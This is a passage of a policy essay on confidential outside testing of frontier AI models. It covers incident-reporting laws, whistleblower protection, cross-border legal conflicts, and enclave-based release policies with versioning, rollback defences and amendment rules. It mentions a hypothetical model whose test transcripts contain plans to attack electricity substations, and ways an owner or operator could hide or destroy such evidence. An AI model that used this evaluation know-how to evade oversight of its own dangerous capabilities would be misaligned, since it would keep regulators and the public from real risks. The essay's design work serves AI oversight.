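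The reporting deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident. In the double-blind pilot with AVERI, the evaluator could read the model's answers and Google could not. An owner that arranges a test this way may never learn enough to have anything to report. An emergency clause that sends the evidence to the owner closes this gap, which may lead some owners to resist it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, all frontier developers will have to report critical safety incidents to the state's Department of Financial Services. They must report within 72 hours of identifying an incident, and large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. Amendments signed in March brought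 the act into line with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that this alignment includes some key definitions, so a test result alone probably won't count as an incident in New York either. Illinois has also enacted incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

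The EU's AI Act (2024) requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply. The code sets reporting deadlines of 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

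European law therefore covers substations better than Californian law does, but only after an attack. The definition requires an incident or malfunction that leads to harm, so a plan in a transcript does not count. The act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, which is when many confidential evaluations take place.

| Rule | Who must report | To whom | Deadline | Does a test result alone count? |
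|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent | 15 days, or 24 hours if imminent | Rarely |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Probably rarely |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of models with systemic risk | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | No |

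None of these reporting duties applies to an outside evaluator. An evaluator can file a report in California as a member of the public, but the Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's. Britain's position was unclear enough that in September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, asked the AI minister which reporting requirements applied to events like the Hugging Face attack. In the same letter, published by the House of Commons as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments by AI companies were still sufficient.

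Contracts can weaken these laws. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal government body, so a release policy signed with a federal testing agency might remove the developer's duty to report to California. Under the European code, developers should include outside evaluators' reports in the safety report they send to the AI Office, but only as far as confidentiality obligations allow. A strict release policy could therefore keep the substation plans from the AI Office without anyone breaking the code.

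### Protection for people who report

SB 53 forbids a frontier developer from using a contract to stop a "covered employee" from reporting a specific and substantial danger that results from a catastrophic risk. It also forbids punishing the employee for such a report. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. But late amendments narrowed who is protected, as Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The final text covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" and does not mention contractors.

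The legislators seem to have meant "covered employees" to be the developer's own staff. The developer must notify covered employees of their rights, either by posting a notice in its workplaces or in writing each year, and a large developer must also give them an internal way to complain. An evaluator could argue that its staff qualify too, because they are employees who assess such risks and the definition does not specify whose employees they must be. It would be unwise to rely on that reading without a court decision.

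The protection also depends on who receives the report. This section protects a covered employee who reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators, so an engineer who tells METR that a model's safeguards were off during a test gets no protection from it, even if telling the attorney general the same thing would have been protected. Other California law protects employees more broadly when they report violations of law, but it too mainly covers reports to officials and superiors.

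The EU's Whistleblower Directive (2019), which the AI Act extends to breaches of its own rules, goes further. It covers self-employed people and those who work under a company's contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. It also protects the organisations they work for, so a developer could not lawfully cancel an evaluator's contract because one of the evaluator's staff had made a protected report. No agreement can waive these rights. If the public is in imminent danger, a person may go to the press without first trying an official channel.

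But the directive protects reports of breaches of EU law. Owning a model that can plan a blackout may break no rule, especially if the owner has not launched it and has not yet been told what it can do. An evaluator would therefore have more protection for reporting that an owner had hidden the finding than for reporting the finding itself.

American federal law has a similar weakness. The Defend Trade Secrets Act (2016) gives individuals, including contractors, immunity under trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to an American official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity might not stop a claim for breach of contract. A Securities and Exchange Commission rule bars anyone from using a confidentiality agreement to stop a person reporting a possible securities violation, which would help if an owner had misled investors about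 its model. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would go further by protecting employees and independent contractors who report a substantial danger to public safety from AI, even if the danger breaks no law. An unpaid evaluator, as METR was in its autumn assessment of Anthropic, might still have to prove that it was a contractor.

Where no statute permits disclosure, a court may still excuse it. In *W v Egdell* (1990), lawyers for a patient who had killed five people hired a psychiatrist, Henry Egdell, to support the patient's application to leave a secure hospital. Egdell concluded that the patient was still dangerous and had a long-standing interest in explosives. The lawyers withdrew the application and kept the report to themselves, so Egdell sent a copy to the hospital, which passed it to the government. The English Court of Appeal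 held that the public interest in safety justified disclosure, although one judge said Egdell could not lawfully have sold the report to a newspaper.

W v Egdell is closer to AI evaluation than Tarasoff is, because Dr Egdell was an outside expert whose client wanted to withhold an unwelcome finding. The case supports telling a responsible official about the substations and counts against publishing. But the patient had already killed people, and officials were about to make decisions about him without important evidence. The argument for disclosure is weaker when nobody has yet misused the model, and an evaluator would have to breach the contract before knowing whether a court would find the disclosure justified.

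### A committee asks for the missing evidence

In a letter of 27 November 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee that covers business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report on how fast the company was improving its models. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Byrne would accept another form of access to the missing material. The letter also asked for the basis of each redaction and set a deadline of 4 December.

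Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. Pip White, its head of UK and Ireland, wrote to Byrne that the redactions had removed confidential information that was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other AI developers. White did not use the term "trade secrets" or cite any law. White gave one reason for all the redactions, accepted that they made METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

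Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that the risk of competitors reading the evidence is a reason not to publish it, but does not rule out showing it privately to a committee. This answers White's reason well. Anthropic could reasonably worry that a committee of politicians is more likely to leak the evidence than a few METR staff, but it did not make that argument, and the committee could have offered a reading room.

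Commons committees have a formal power to send for "persons, papers and records", but Byrne made a request instead of using it. A formal demand would have been hard to enforce anyway, because the Commons last fined anyone in 1666 and cannot easily obtain documents that an American company keeps in America. The European Commission is better placed because the AI Act lets it demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine those that do not comply.

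Whether a legislature gets documents can depend more on where their holder is than on its formal powers. In 2018 another Commons committee wanted internal Facebook documents that a Californian court had ordered the parties to a lawsuit to keep sealed. Ted Kramer, whose company was suing Facebook, was visiting London with copies. A parliamentary officer went to his hotel, and Kramer was warned of possible fines and imprisonment. He had to disobey either Parliament or the Californian court, and he handed the documents over. The committee published many of them.

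A demand for documents is a poor substitute for an emergency clause. Byrne wrote 22 days after METR published its report, and only because METR had used its right to say that important evidence was missing. Without such a statement, nobody on a committee would think to ask for the transcripts behind four "low" ratings.

### When one state's duty is another state's crime

Suppose the model's owner is American, the evaluator is an institute run by a rival government, and the vulnerable substations are in the evaluator's country. The institute's staff have read the plans in a supervised run. Their country's law may require them to tell a ministry about a threat to the electricity grid. But if the warning contains the owner's trade secrets, an American prosecutor could treat it as economic espionage for a foreign government, which carries up to 15 years in prison. The immunity in the Defend Trade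 Secrets Act would not protect the staff, because it does not cover disclosures to foreign officials.

Any whistleblower protection the staff have at home would not bind an American court. This would matter most to an evaluator working at the owner's offices, who could be arrested before getting home. The staff's own government might also compel them to disclose what they learn. China's National Intelligence Law (2017), for instance, requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. An owner should therefore assume that a rival government can obtain anything its evaluators have read, even if they promised to keep it confidential.

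The conflict can also prevent an evaluator from warning the model's owner. Suppose a Chinese institute finds that an American model can exploit an unpatched flaw in the Chinese software that controls the substations. Chinese rules from 2021 forbid people who find software flaws from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the software's maker. If the emergency clause requires the institute to send its evidence to the model's American owner first, the institute would break Chinese law by complying.

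A sealed run avoids most of this, since nobody has read anything that a government could demand. Sealed evidence brings the problem back if enough key holders to open it live under one legal system. With five holders and a quorum of three, any split between two countries puts at least three holders in one of them, where courts or police could order them to open the evidence. Placing two holders in each country and one in a neutral third country would prevent either state from doing so alone. The neutral holder would need strong protection from pressure.

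States can also change their laws to suit an agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives international inspectors much the same immunities as diplomats and protects their papers, so the state they are inspecting cannot simply arrest them or seize their notes. AI inspectors would need similar immunity in the owner's country, and their home country would need to exempt them from any duty to report what they had seen. Their home government would find that exemption hard to honor if it suspected a threat to its own power grid.

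### Why the policy should list legal duties

An owner that counts only the permitted outputs will underestimate its worst case, because the law may require other disclosures. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, sort the security risks of outside testing into seven categories, including model theft and accidental exposure. None of the categories covers lawful demands, and they limited their study to evaluation companies and independent researchers, leaving out regulators and police. That limit is sensible for a study of security, but the parties to a release policy need to cover both security risks and lawful demands.

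The policy should therefore name each reporting law the parties know applies to them and state whom it binds, what triggers it, who receives the report and how soon. It should also list any secrecy law that could forbid a step in the emergency clause. If the American owner and the Chinese institute had done this, they would have found the rule on software flaws before the test. They could then have arranged for the evaluator to write to the software's maker, or kept that part of the test sealed.

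Deadlines need particular care. Under the sample clause, an official might hear of a danger 48 hours after the evaluator invokes the clause, and would hear nothing if the panel voted no. But the owner receives the evidence immediately. If it reveals a critical safety incident with an imminent risk to life, California gives the owner 24 hours to report it, and the panel's vote cannot extend that deadline. The thresholds also differ, because SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by deaths or serious injuries to more than 50 people, while the sample clause requires more than 100 deaths. The owner could therefore have a duty to report a danger that the evaluator is not allowed to disclose.

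A list made beforehand also reduces what a legal report reveals. If the owner first learns of an evaluator's reporting duty when the evaluator asks a lawyer about it during a test, the owner may infer that there is something to report. The policy can require a party that receives a legal demand to tell the other side at once, so that the owner can ask a court to narrow it. This will not always be possible, because some orders, such as American national security letters, can forbid the recipient from mentioning them. The list should include the possibility of such orders.

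## Versions, expiry and renegotiation

A release policy that lists every legal duty will soon become outdated. For example, a policy signed a month before New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 may need to be amended when it does. The parties may also want to add a hazard or fix a bug in the release code. Each amendment creates a new version, and the parties must then decide which version governs the data they have already uploaded.

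### How an enclave keeps to one version

The parties hash each version of the policy and include the hash in the attestation, so anyone about to upload a secret can check which rules the enclave is enforcing. If each result also included the policy's hash, alongside the hashes that Schnabl and colleagues already attach, a reader could see that four "low" ratings came from version 1, which had no category for infrastructure.

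A label does not stop anyone from running the same data under different rules, so designers also control the decryption keys. Google does this in a system for studying how people use AI tools, which Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*. Each user's device encrypts its data and attaches an access policy listing the exact programs that may process it. A key service, itself running in enclaves, gives a key only to an enclave whose attested code is on that list. The device uploads data only if the policy is in a public log, so Google cannot show different policies to different users. In an AI test, the weights and the questions would take the place of the users' data.

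Someone who controls the server could still try to restore an old state. Suppose the policy allows three runs for each model version, and the enclave keeps its count on an ordinary disk. The operator copies the disk before the first run and restores the copy after the third. The old count still has a valid signature, so the operator gets three more runs. The operator could use the same method to bring back version 1 of the policy after the parties had replaced it with a stricter one.

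The usual defence is a hardware counter that can go up but never down. Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025), in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, explain how it works:

1. The enclave hashes each item it needs to remember, such as the policy and the tally of runs, and combines the hashes into one.
2. It raises the counter and signs the combined hash together with the counter's new value.
3. It saves the signed record on the untrusted disk.
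4. Whenever it reads the record again, it compares the saved value with the counter. If they differ, the record is out of date and the enclave rejects it.

*Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) points out that if the server crashes after the counter goes up but before the disk saves the new record, the mismatch looks exactly like an attack. An honest operator could then be falsely accused. Burke and colleagues add that the newer enclaves from Intel and AMD mostly lack built-in counters, so designers need a separate security chip or an outside counter service. Google's key service keeps its records in the memory of several enclaves that copy one another. An operator who restarts them all to clear the records also destroys the keys.

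*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of Google's system that also lets a crashed job resume only from a point after its last released result. Otherwise the operator could make the job release the same result again with different random noise, and learn more from the two releases together than from either alone.

The key service is an obvious target because whoever controls its rules can amend the release policy without asking anyone. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) gives the example of an intruder who takes over a model owner's cloud account, edits the key service's policy and decrypts the weights. If the same service protected the keys to the evaluator's questions, the owner's staff could presumably decrypt those too. Any change to the key service's rules should therefore require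 signatures from both the model owner and the evaluator.

### Why old data should stay under old rules

Data gathered under version 1 of the release rules should be released only under version 1, unless everyone whom that version protects consents. Otherwise, an owner that accepted the release of four ratings as its worst case could have its transcripts released under a later version.

The rule is useful even though the owner has to agree to an amendment, because some of the people a policy protects may have no vote. For example, AVERI and Google could not fairly agree between themselves to publish MLCommons' questions. A treaty body might also amend its rules by majority vote. And an owner may accept looser rules for its next model without accepting them for its previous one.

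The rule should protect the right to receive a result as well as the right to keep a secret. Suppose the owner sees a "high" rating for cyberattacks and proposes a version 2 of the rule that drops that category. If version 2 applied to the earlier run, the evaluator would lose a rating it was already entitled to receive.

Access policies attached at upload enforce most of this, since the key service will not give version 1's data to a program that version 1 does not list. But the rule can conflict with good security practice. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (Wilde, Briongos and colleagues, 2026) states the usual requirement that once a device installs a new version of its software, it must reject every earlier one. Otherwise an attacker could reinstall code with a known flaw. If the parties used one version number for both rules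 and software, a security fix would make the old data inaccessible, because version 1 would be unsafe to run and the data's access policy would not allow version 2.

The parties can avoid this by numbering the rules and the software separately. Rules version 1 might first run on software 1.0 and later on software 1.1, which fixes the flaw but releases exactly the same things. Both sides would check that the releases are unchanged before signing the new software. They need to plan for software updates before the first upload, because an enclave normally encrypts its stored data with a key tied to one processor and one exact program. Wilde and colleagues say that the only current way to update such an enclave is to take the code, data and keys out unencrypted, which would expose the secret model that the enclave is meant to protect.

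Sometimes a new version is faulty and the parties want to restore the old one. Burke and colleagues designed a system in which an administrator can restore an earlier version only if a written policy allows it. A log that nobody can secretly alter records who restored a version and why, and the parties can mark a version as permanently ineligible for restoration. Restoring an earlier version of a release policy should require the same signatures as any other amendment.

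### What happens when a version expires

An expiry date limits how long a secret is at risk, but it is hard to enforce. In Google's system, the key service erases each key on its expiry date, after which even an approved program cannot read the data. Cheu and colleagues admit that outsiders cannot verify the erasure, partly because an enclave has no easy way to learn the true time. The service relies on the operator's clock and never lets the recorded time go backwards. An operator who sets the clock far ahead destroys its own data, so Google has a reason to keep the clock accurate.

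In an AI test, the incentive could be reversed. An owner that runs the enclave would gain from a fast clock if it wanted to get rid of sealed evidence of the substation plans. The time should therefore come from several outside sources, or from a neutral party that both sides trust.

The parties also have to choose what happens if they have not agreed on a new version by the expiry date.

| Default at expiry | Who gains if talks fail | What happens to sealed evidence about the substations |
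|---|---|---|
| Release stops, but the data stay encrypted | The owner | It survives, but nobody may open it |
| The old rules continue | Whoever prefers the old rules | The panel can still open it |
| The key service destroys the keys | Whoever has something to hide | Nobody can ever read it |

Stopping release at expiry suits a cautious owner, but the emergency clause would also lapse, so a danger found on the last day could not be disclosed. If the old rules continue, the emergency clause survives, but the list of four hazards also stays in force, perhaps for years. Destruction gives the best protection against hackers, courts and future governments, but it is irreversible.

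A mixture seems best, in which ordinary release stops at expiry but the emergency clause and the sealed evidence last another 90 days. The key service would then erase the keys unless the panel still had a case open. The owner would know the latest date on which anything could normally be released, and an evaluator could not lose an urgent finding merely because the legal work took too long. The evaluator's duty of confidentiality about anything its staff had read could end on a different date.

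### When a request gives the finding away

A request to amend the policy can reveal something the policy was supposed to keep secret. Suppose again that 20 of 1,000 models, or 2%, are alarming. Suppose also that evaluators request an amendment for half of the alarming models, because the schema cannot express what they found, and for 1% of the 980 harmless ones. That makes 10 requests for alarming models and roughly 10 for harmless ones, so a request raises the probability that a model is alarming from 2% to about 50%.

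In general, if a share p of models is alarming and evaluators request changes for a share a of those and a share h of the harmless ones, the probability after a request is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)h).

A request for changes is informative mainly because evaluators rarely make one when a model is harmless. If they made one in 10% of harmless cases, a request would raise the probability that the model is harmful to only 9%. At 25%, it would raise the probability to 4%, and at 50%, it would not change it.

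The harm depends on who sees the request. If only the owner sees it, the owner gets an early warning and could use it to fix the model or hide the evidence. If other developers or states have to approve the amendment, they learn something about the owner's model that the schema was meant to withhold. The wording may reveal more than the probability does, because anyone who reads a proposal to add "physical infrastructure" learns which area to examine.

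One remedy is to consider amendments only at scheduled reviews. If these are quarterly, evaluators will bring routine proposals along with urgent ones. If they propose an amendment after 60% of alarming tests and 50% of harmless ones, a proposal raises the probability that a test was alarming only from 2% to 2.4%. The wording of a proposal could still be revealing, but the evaluator could submit proposals from several tests together without saying which test prompted which. If one of ten models had prompted a revealing proposal, the probability of an alarming result would be about 6% for each model.

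The drawback of this remedy is delay. A danger found the day after a review would wait three months for the next one, so the emergency clause has to cover anything urgent.

### Changing the rules while the results are sealed

If the people who propose an amendment have not seen the results, they will propose it equally often for alarming and harmless models, so the probability stays at 2%. Drug researchers have long had a version of this rule. E9, the 1998 international guideline on trial statistics, lets them revise their analysis plan after looking at the data with the treatment labels hidden. They must finish the revision before anyone reveals the labels, and must record the dates of both.

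A trial of the antiviral drug remdesivir shows how useful this can be. A US government institute began the trial in February 2020, with patients' condition on day 15 as the main measure. On 22 March, when 72 patients had enrolled, statisticians who did not know which patients were getting the drug proposed measuring time to recovery instead. Evidence from outside the trial had suggested that Covid-19 lasted longer than expected. Some doctors were suspicious when the change became public in April, shortly before the results. But the records showed that the statisticians had seen no outcomes, and the researchers also reported the old measure, which favoured the drug too.

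An enclave could make such a record hard to fake. The parties would enter the hash of version 2 in a public log while the answers were still encrypted, and the key service would decrypt the answers only after checking the entry. The parties could also release the result under both versions, as the remdesivir researchers did.

Changes made by people who have seen the results are harder to handle. In some trials, a committee that knows which patients got the drug may enlarge the study according to a formula fixed beforehand. In its 2019 guidance on adaptive trials, the US Food and Drug Administration warns that anyone who knows the formula and the new size may be able to work out the interim result. It suggests keeping the details from most people, or changing the size in a few large steps so that many results lead to the same size. Evaluators could likewise choose from three or four standard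 amendments, each adding several hazards at once. A request for the package that included infrastructure would then reveal less than a request for infrastructure alone.

Sealed amendments let the parties respond to news from outside the test, such as a report that some other model can plan blackouts. Their serious limitation in an emergency is that they do not help with a danger that only this test has revealed, because nobody who has seen that danger may take part in amending the rules.

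### Technical changes and disputed ones

Requiring everyone's agreement for every change would make it hard to fix even a spelling mistake in the release code. To avoid this kind of problem, the Chemical Weapons Convention has two procedures. An amendment to the main text needs a special conference, at which a majority of all member states must vote in favour and none may vote against. Every state that voted in favour must then ratify it. Administrative or technical changes to most of the annexes are approved if the treaty's executive council recommends them and no state objects within 90 days. They normally take effect 180 days after approval.

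The drafters excluded some annex provisions from the simplified procedure, including the general principles for handling confidential information and the rules that protect secrets during inspections. AI evaluators could do the same by allowing quick approval for a bug fix or a new file format but not for any change that lets more information leave the enclave.

Even the quick procedure can be slow when a technical change has political consequences. After the nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, several states proposed adding chemicals of that type to the treaty's lists. After an objection, the proposals went to the full conference, which approved the additions in November 2019. They took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. Adding a hazard to an AI schema could be just as contentious if one developer's model were the obvious reason for it.

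A party may also try to return to an older version on its own. States that accept nuclear inspections agree on detailed rules with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). One of these rules, Code 3.1, sets the deadline for providing the design of a new facility. The original version allowed states to wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The modified version, which Iran accepted in 2003, requires the design information as soon as the state decides to build. In March 2007, days after the UN Security Council tightened sanctions, Iran said it was suspending the modified version and returning to the original. The IAEA replied that neither side could change the rules alone and that the agreement had no procedure for suspending them. Iran argued that its parliament had never ratified the change.

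In September 2009 Iran told the IAEA about an enrichment plant it was building near Qom. Iran said it had decided to build the plant in the second half of 2007. Iran was applying the original rule, under which it had nothing to report yet, while the IAEA was applying the modified rule, under which Iran was about two years late. Iran agreed to follow the modified rule again under the 2015 nuclear deal, then stopped in February 2021.

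A key service could prevent part of this by rejecting new uploads under a version the parties have replaced, but no counter can make a state upload a model. The policy should therefore specify whether a party may suspend a version, how much notice it must give, and what happens to evidence already in the enclave.

### Waiting periods and emergency councils

Applying each change only to future runs can also protect an owner, because old data stays under the old rules. But this doesn't hide the reason for the request, which still raises the probability to about 50%. It also gives little protection if the evaluator can repeat the test under version 2 the next morning. The owner should be free to refuse a repeat, although refusing may look suspicious.

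A delay before the change takes effect gives the owner time to decide whether to withdraw a model that the evaluator has not yet tested. Like the rule on future runs, the delay doesn't make the request less revealing. Its drawbacks are clearest in blockchain projects, where users vote on changes to software that controls their money. Many of these projects use a time lock, code that holds an approved change for a fixed period so that users who dislike it can take their money out.

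In September 2021, a faulty update made Compound, a lending service, start paying out tokens worth tens of millions of dollars. Everybody could see the error, but Compound had no quicker way to stop the payments than the seven-day process it used for every change.

Beanstalk, another blockchain project, did have an emergency procedure, which let a two-thirds majority approve a change once the proposal was a day old. In April 2022 an attacker borrowed enough money to control more than two-thirds of the votes for a single transaction. The attacker used those votes to approve a proposal that transferred the project's funds, and Beanstalk lost about $182 million.

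Arbitrum, a network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, gives its emergency powers to an elected council of 12 people. Any nine members can change the software immediately, but they must later publish an explanation. This is safer than Beanstalk's procedure because nobody can borrow a council seat, though users have to trust the nine members who make the change.

A council for AI tests could have the power to stop all releases when someone finds a leak in the code, but not to loosen the rules. It wouldn't need a second power to issue warnings, because the panel in the sample emergency clause can already approve disclosures under the existing policy. Approving one doesn't amend the policy, so a 30-day wait for amendments wouldn't delay a warning about the substations.

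### Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment

All these safeguards depend on more than one party having to agree. Anthropic, by contrast, can amend its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, without anyone else's agreement. From 2023 the policy committed Anthropic to pause development or deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place for a more dangerous model. Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026.

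Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2023 version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The 2024 version broadened this exception to cover cases where a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. The 2026 version goes further, and Anthropic now promises to delay development only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead or all its leading competitors have strong safety measures.

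Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as the main reason for the change. If one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

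Anthropic (2026) also found its thresholds much harder to apply than it had expected. By 2026 its models passed most quick tests for biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove the risk was high either. Government action had been slow, and one company might not be able to achieve some safeguards at higher levels alone.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the old rules put distorting pressure on the company's risk assessments. If declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could lead to a pause of several years, staff had a reason to conclude that it hadn't. An emergency clause with severe automatic consequences could similarly discourage people from concluding that there is an emergency. Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits rather than presume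 it is bad because it changes an earlier promise.

The critics mostly object to how Anthropic had described the old promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that people relied on it and that breaking it makes future agreements between companies and with governments harder. The post quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, as saying that Anthropic employees said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to drop it, but that people should still hold the company to account for breaking a promise. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments, but on balance they prefer honesty about Anthropic's limits to a promise it would not have kept.

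Even an honest amendment doesn't restore what people gave up in reliance on the old version. Someone who took a job at Anthropic because of the pause commitment cannot get back the years they spent there. An owner that has already uploaded its weights would be in a similar position, which is a strong reason to apply changes only to future data.

The timing is more to Anthropic's credit. It made the change before its models reached the higher levels, and Mowshowitz agrees that this was better than doing so just before a release. Anthropic had already seen how its thresholds worked in practice, so it did not make the change blind. But the timing was better than on 14 May 2025, when Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its third level of security had to stop, eight days before activating that level for a new model.

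Anthropic's records are better than its amendment procedure. Anthropic (2026) lists four more versions by July 2026, each with a marked-up copy of the changes. But the chief executive and one other officer propose each change, and the board approves it after consulting a trust that helps oversee Anthropic. Nobody outside the company has to consent, and Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect.

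Anthropic announced a pause anyway on 30 November 2026. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This supports Karnofsky's view that a company can act cautiously without a binding promise. But the announcement covered general release, not development, and nobody outside the company could have counted on it in advance.

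### Hold-up at renewal

When both sides must sign every change, either can refuse to sign until the other makes concessions. Economists call this hold-up. It is most effective after the other side has spent money on something worth little outside the relationship.

Suppose an evaluator spends 60 on a test designed for one owner's model. Continued access would be worth 100 to the evaluator, but the test would be worth only 10 anywhere else. When the policy comes up for renewal, the owner says it will sign only if the evaluator drops a hazard or gives up some of its right to publish. The evaluator is better off accepting any terms worth more than 10. If the two sides split the remaining 90 equally, the evaluator ends up with 55, less than the 60 it spent. An evaluator that expected this would have built a cheaper and shallower test.

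The evaluator can do the same to the owner. If the owner has told its customers that it will launch on Monday with an outside evaluation, the evaluator can demand new publication rights the Friday before. A legal duty to commission an audit, such as the one in Illinois from 2028, would strengthen the evaluator's position if few other auditors were available.

What happens by default at expiry largely determines who can use refusal to renew as a threat. If the old rules continue, neither side can, because refusing changes nothing. But a party that likes the old rules can then block every improvement, including adding a fifth hazard. If the key service instead destroys the data at expiry, an owner with something to hide can get it destroyed by letting the talks drag on until then.

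The parties can reduce hold-up by renewing their agreement well before a launch and before anyone opens new results. They can also limit what each side may veto. *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration* describes a prototype in which everyone whose data a computation would affect votes on whether to run it. This gives them control, but it also lets them demand something in return for each vote. The parties need a veto over anything that increases what can leave the enclave, because it protects their secrets, but they do not need one over keeping existing evidence safe.

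In 2020, the United States tried to use the renewal of New START as leverage. The treaty limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons and let each side inspect the other's. It was due to expire on 5 February 2021 unless both agreed to extend it. Russia offered an unconditional extension. The American government first wanted China to join the talks, then offered one more year in return for a freeze on all nuclear warheads. The two sides could not agree on how to verify the freeze, and a new American administration accepted an unconditional five-year extension two days before the deadline. The treaty allowed no second extension, and its inspection rights ended when it expired in February 2026. If an AI agreement between two states expired in this way, its emergency clause would stay in force for another 90 days if they had chosen the mixed default.
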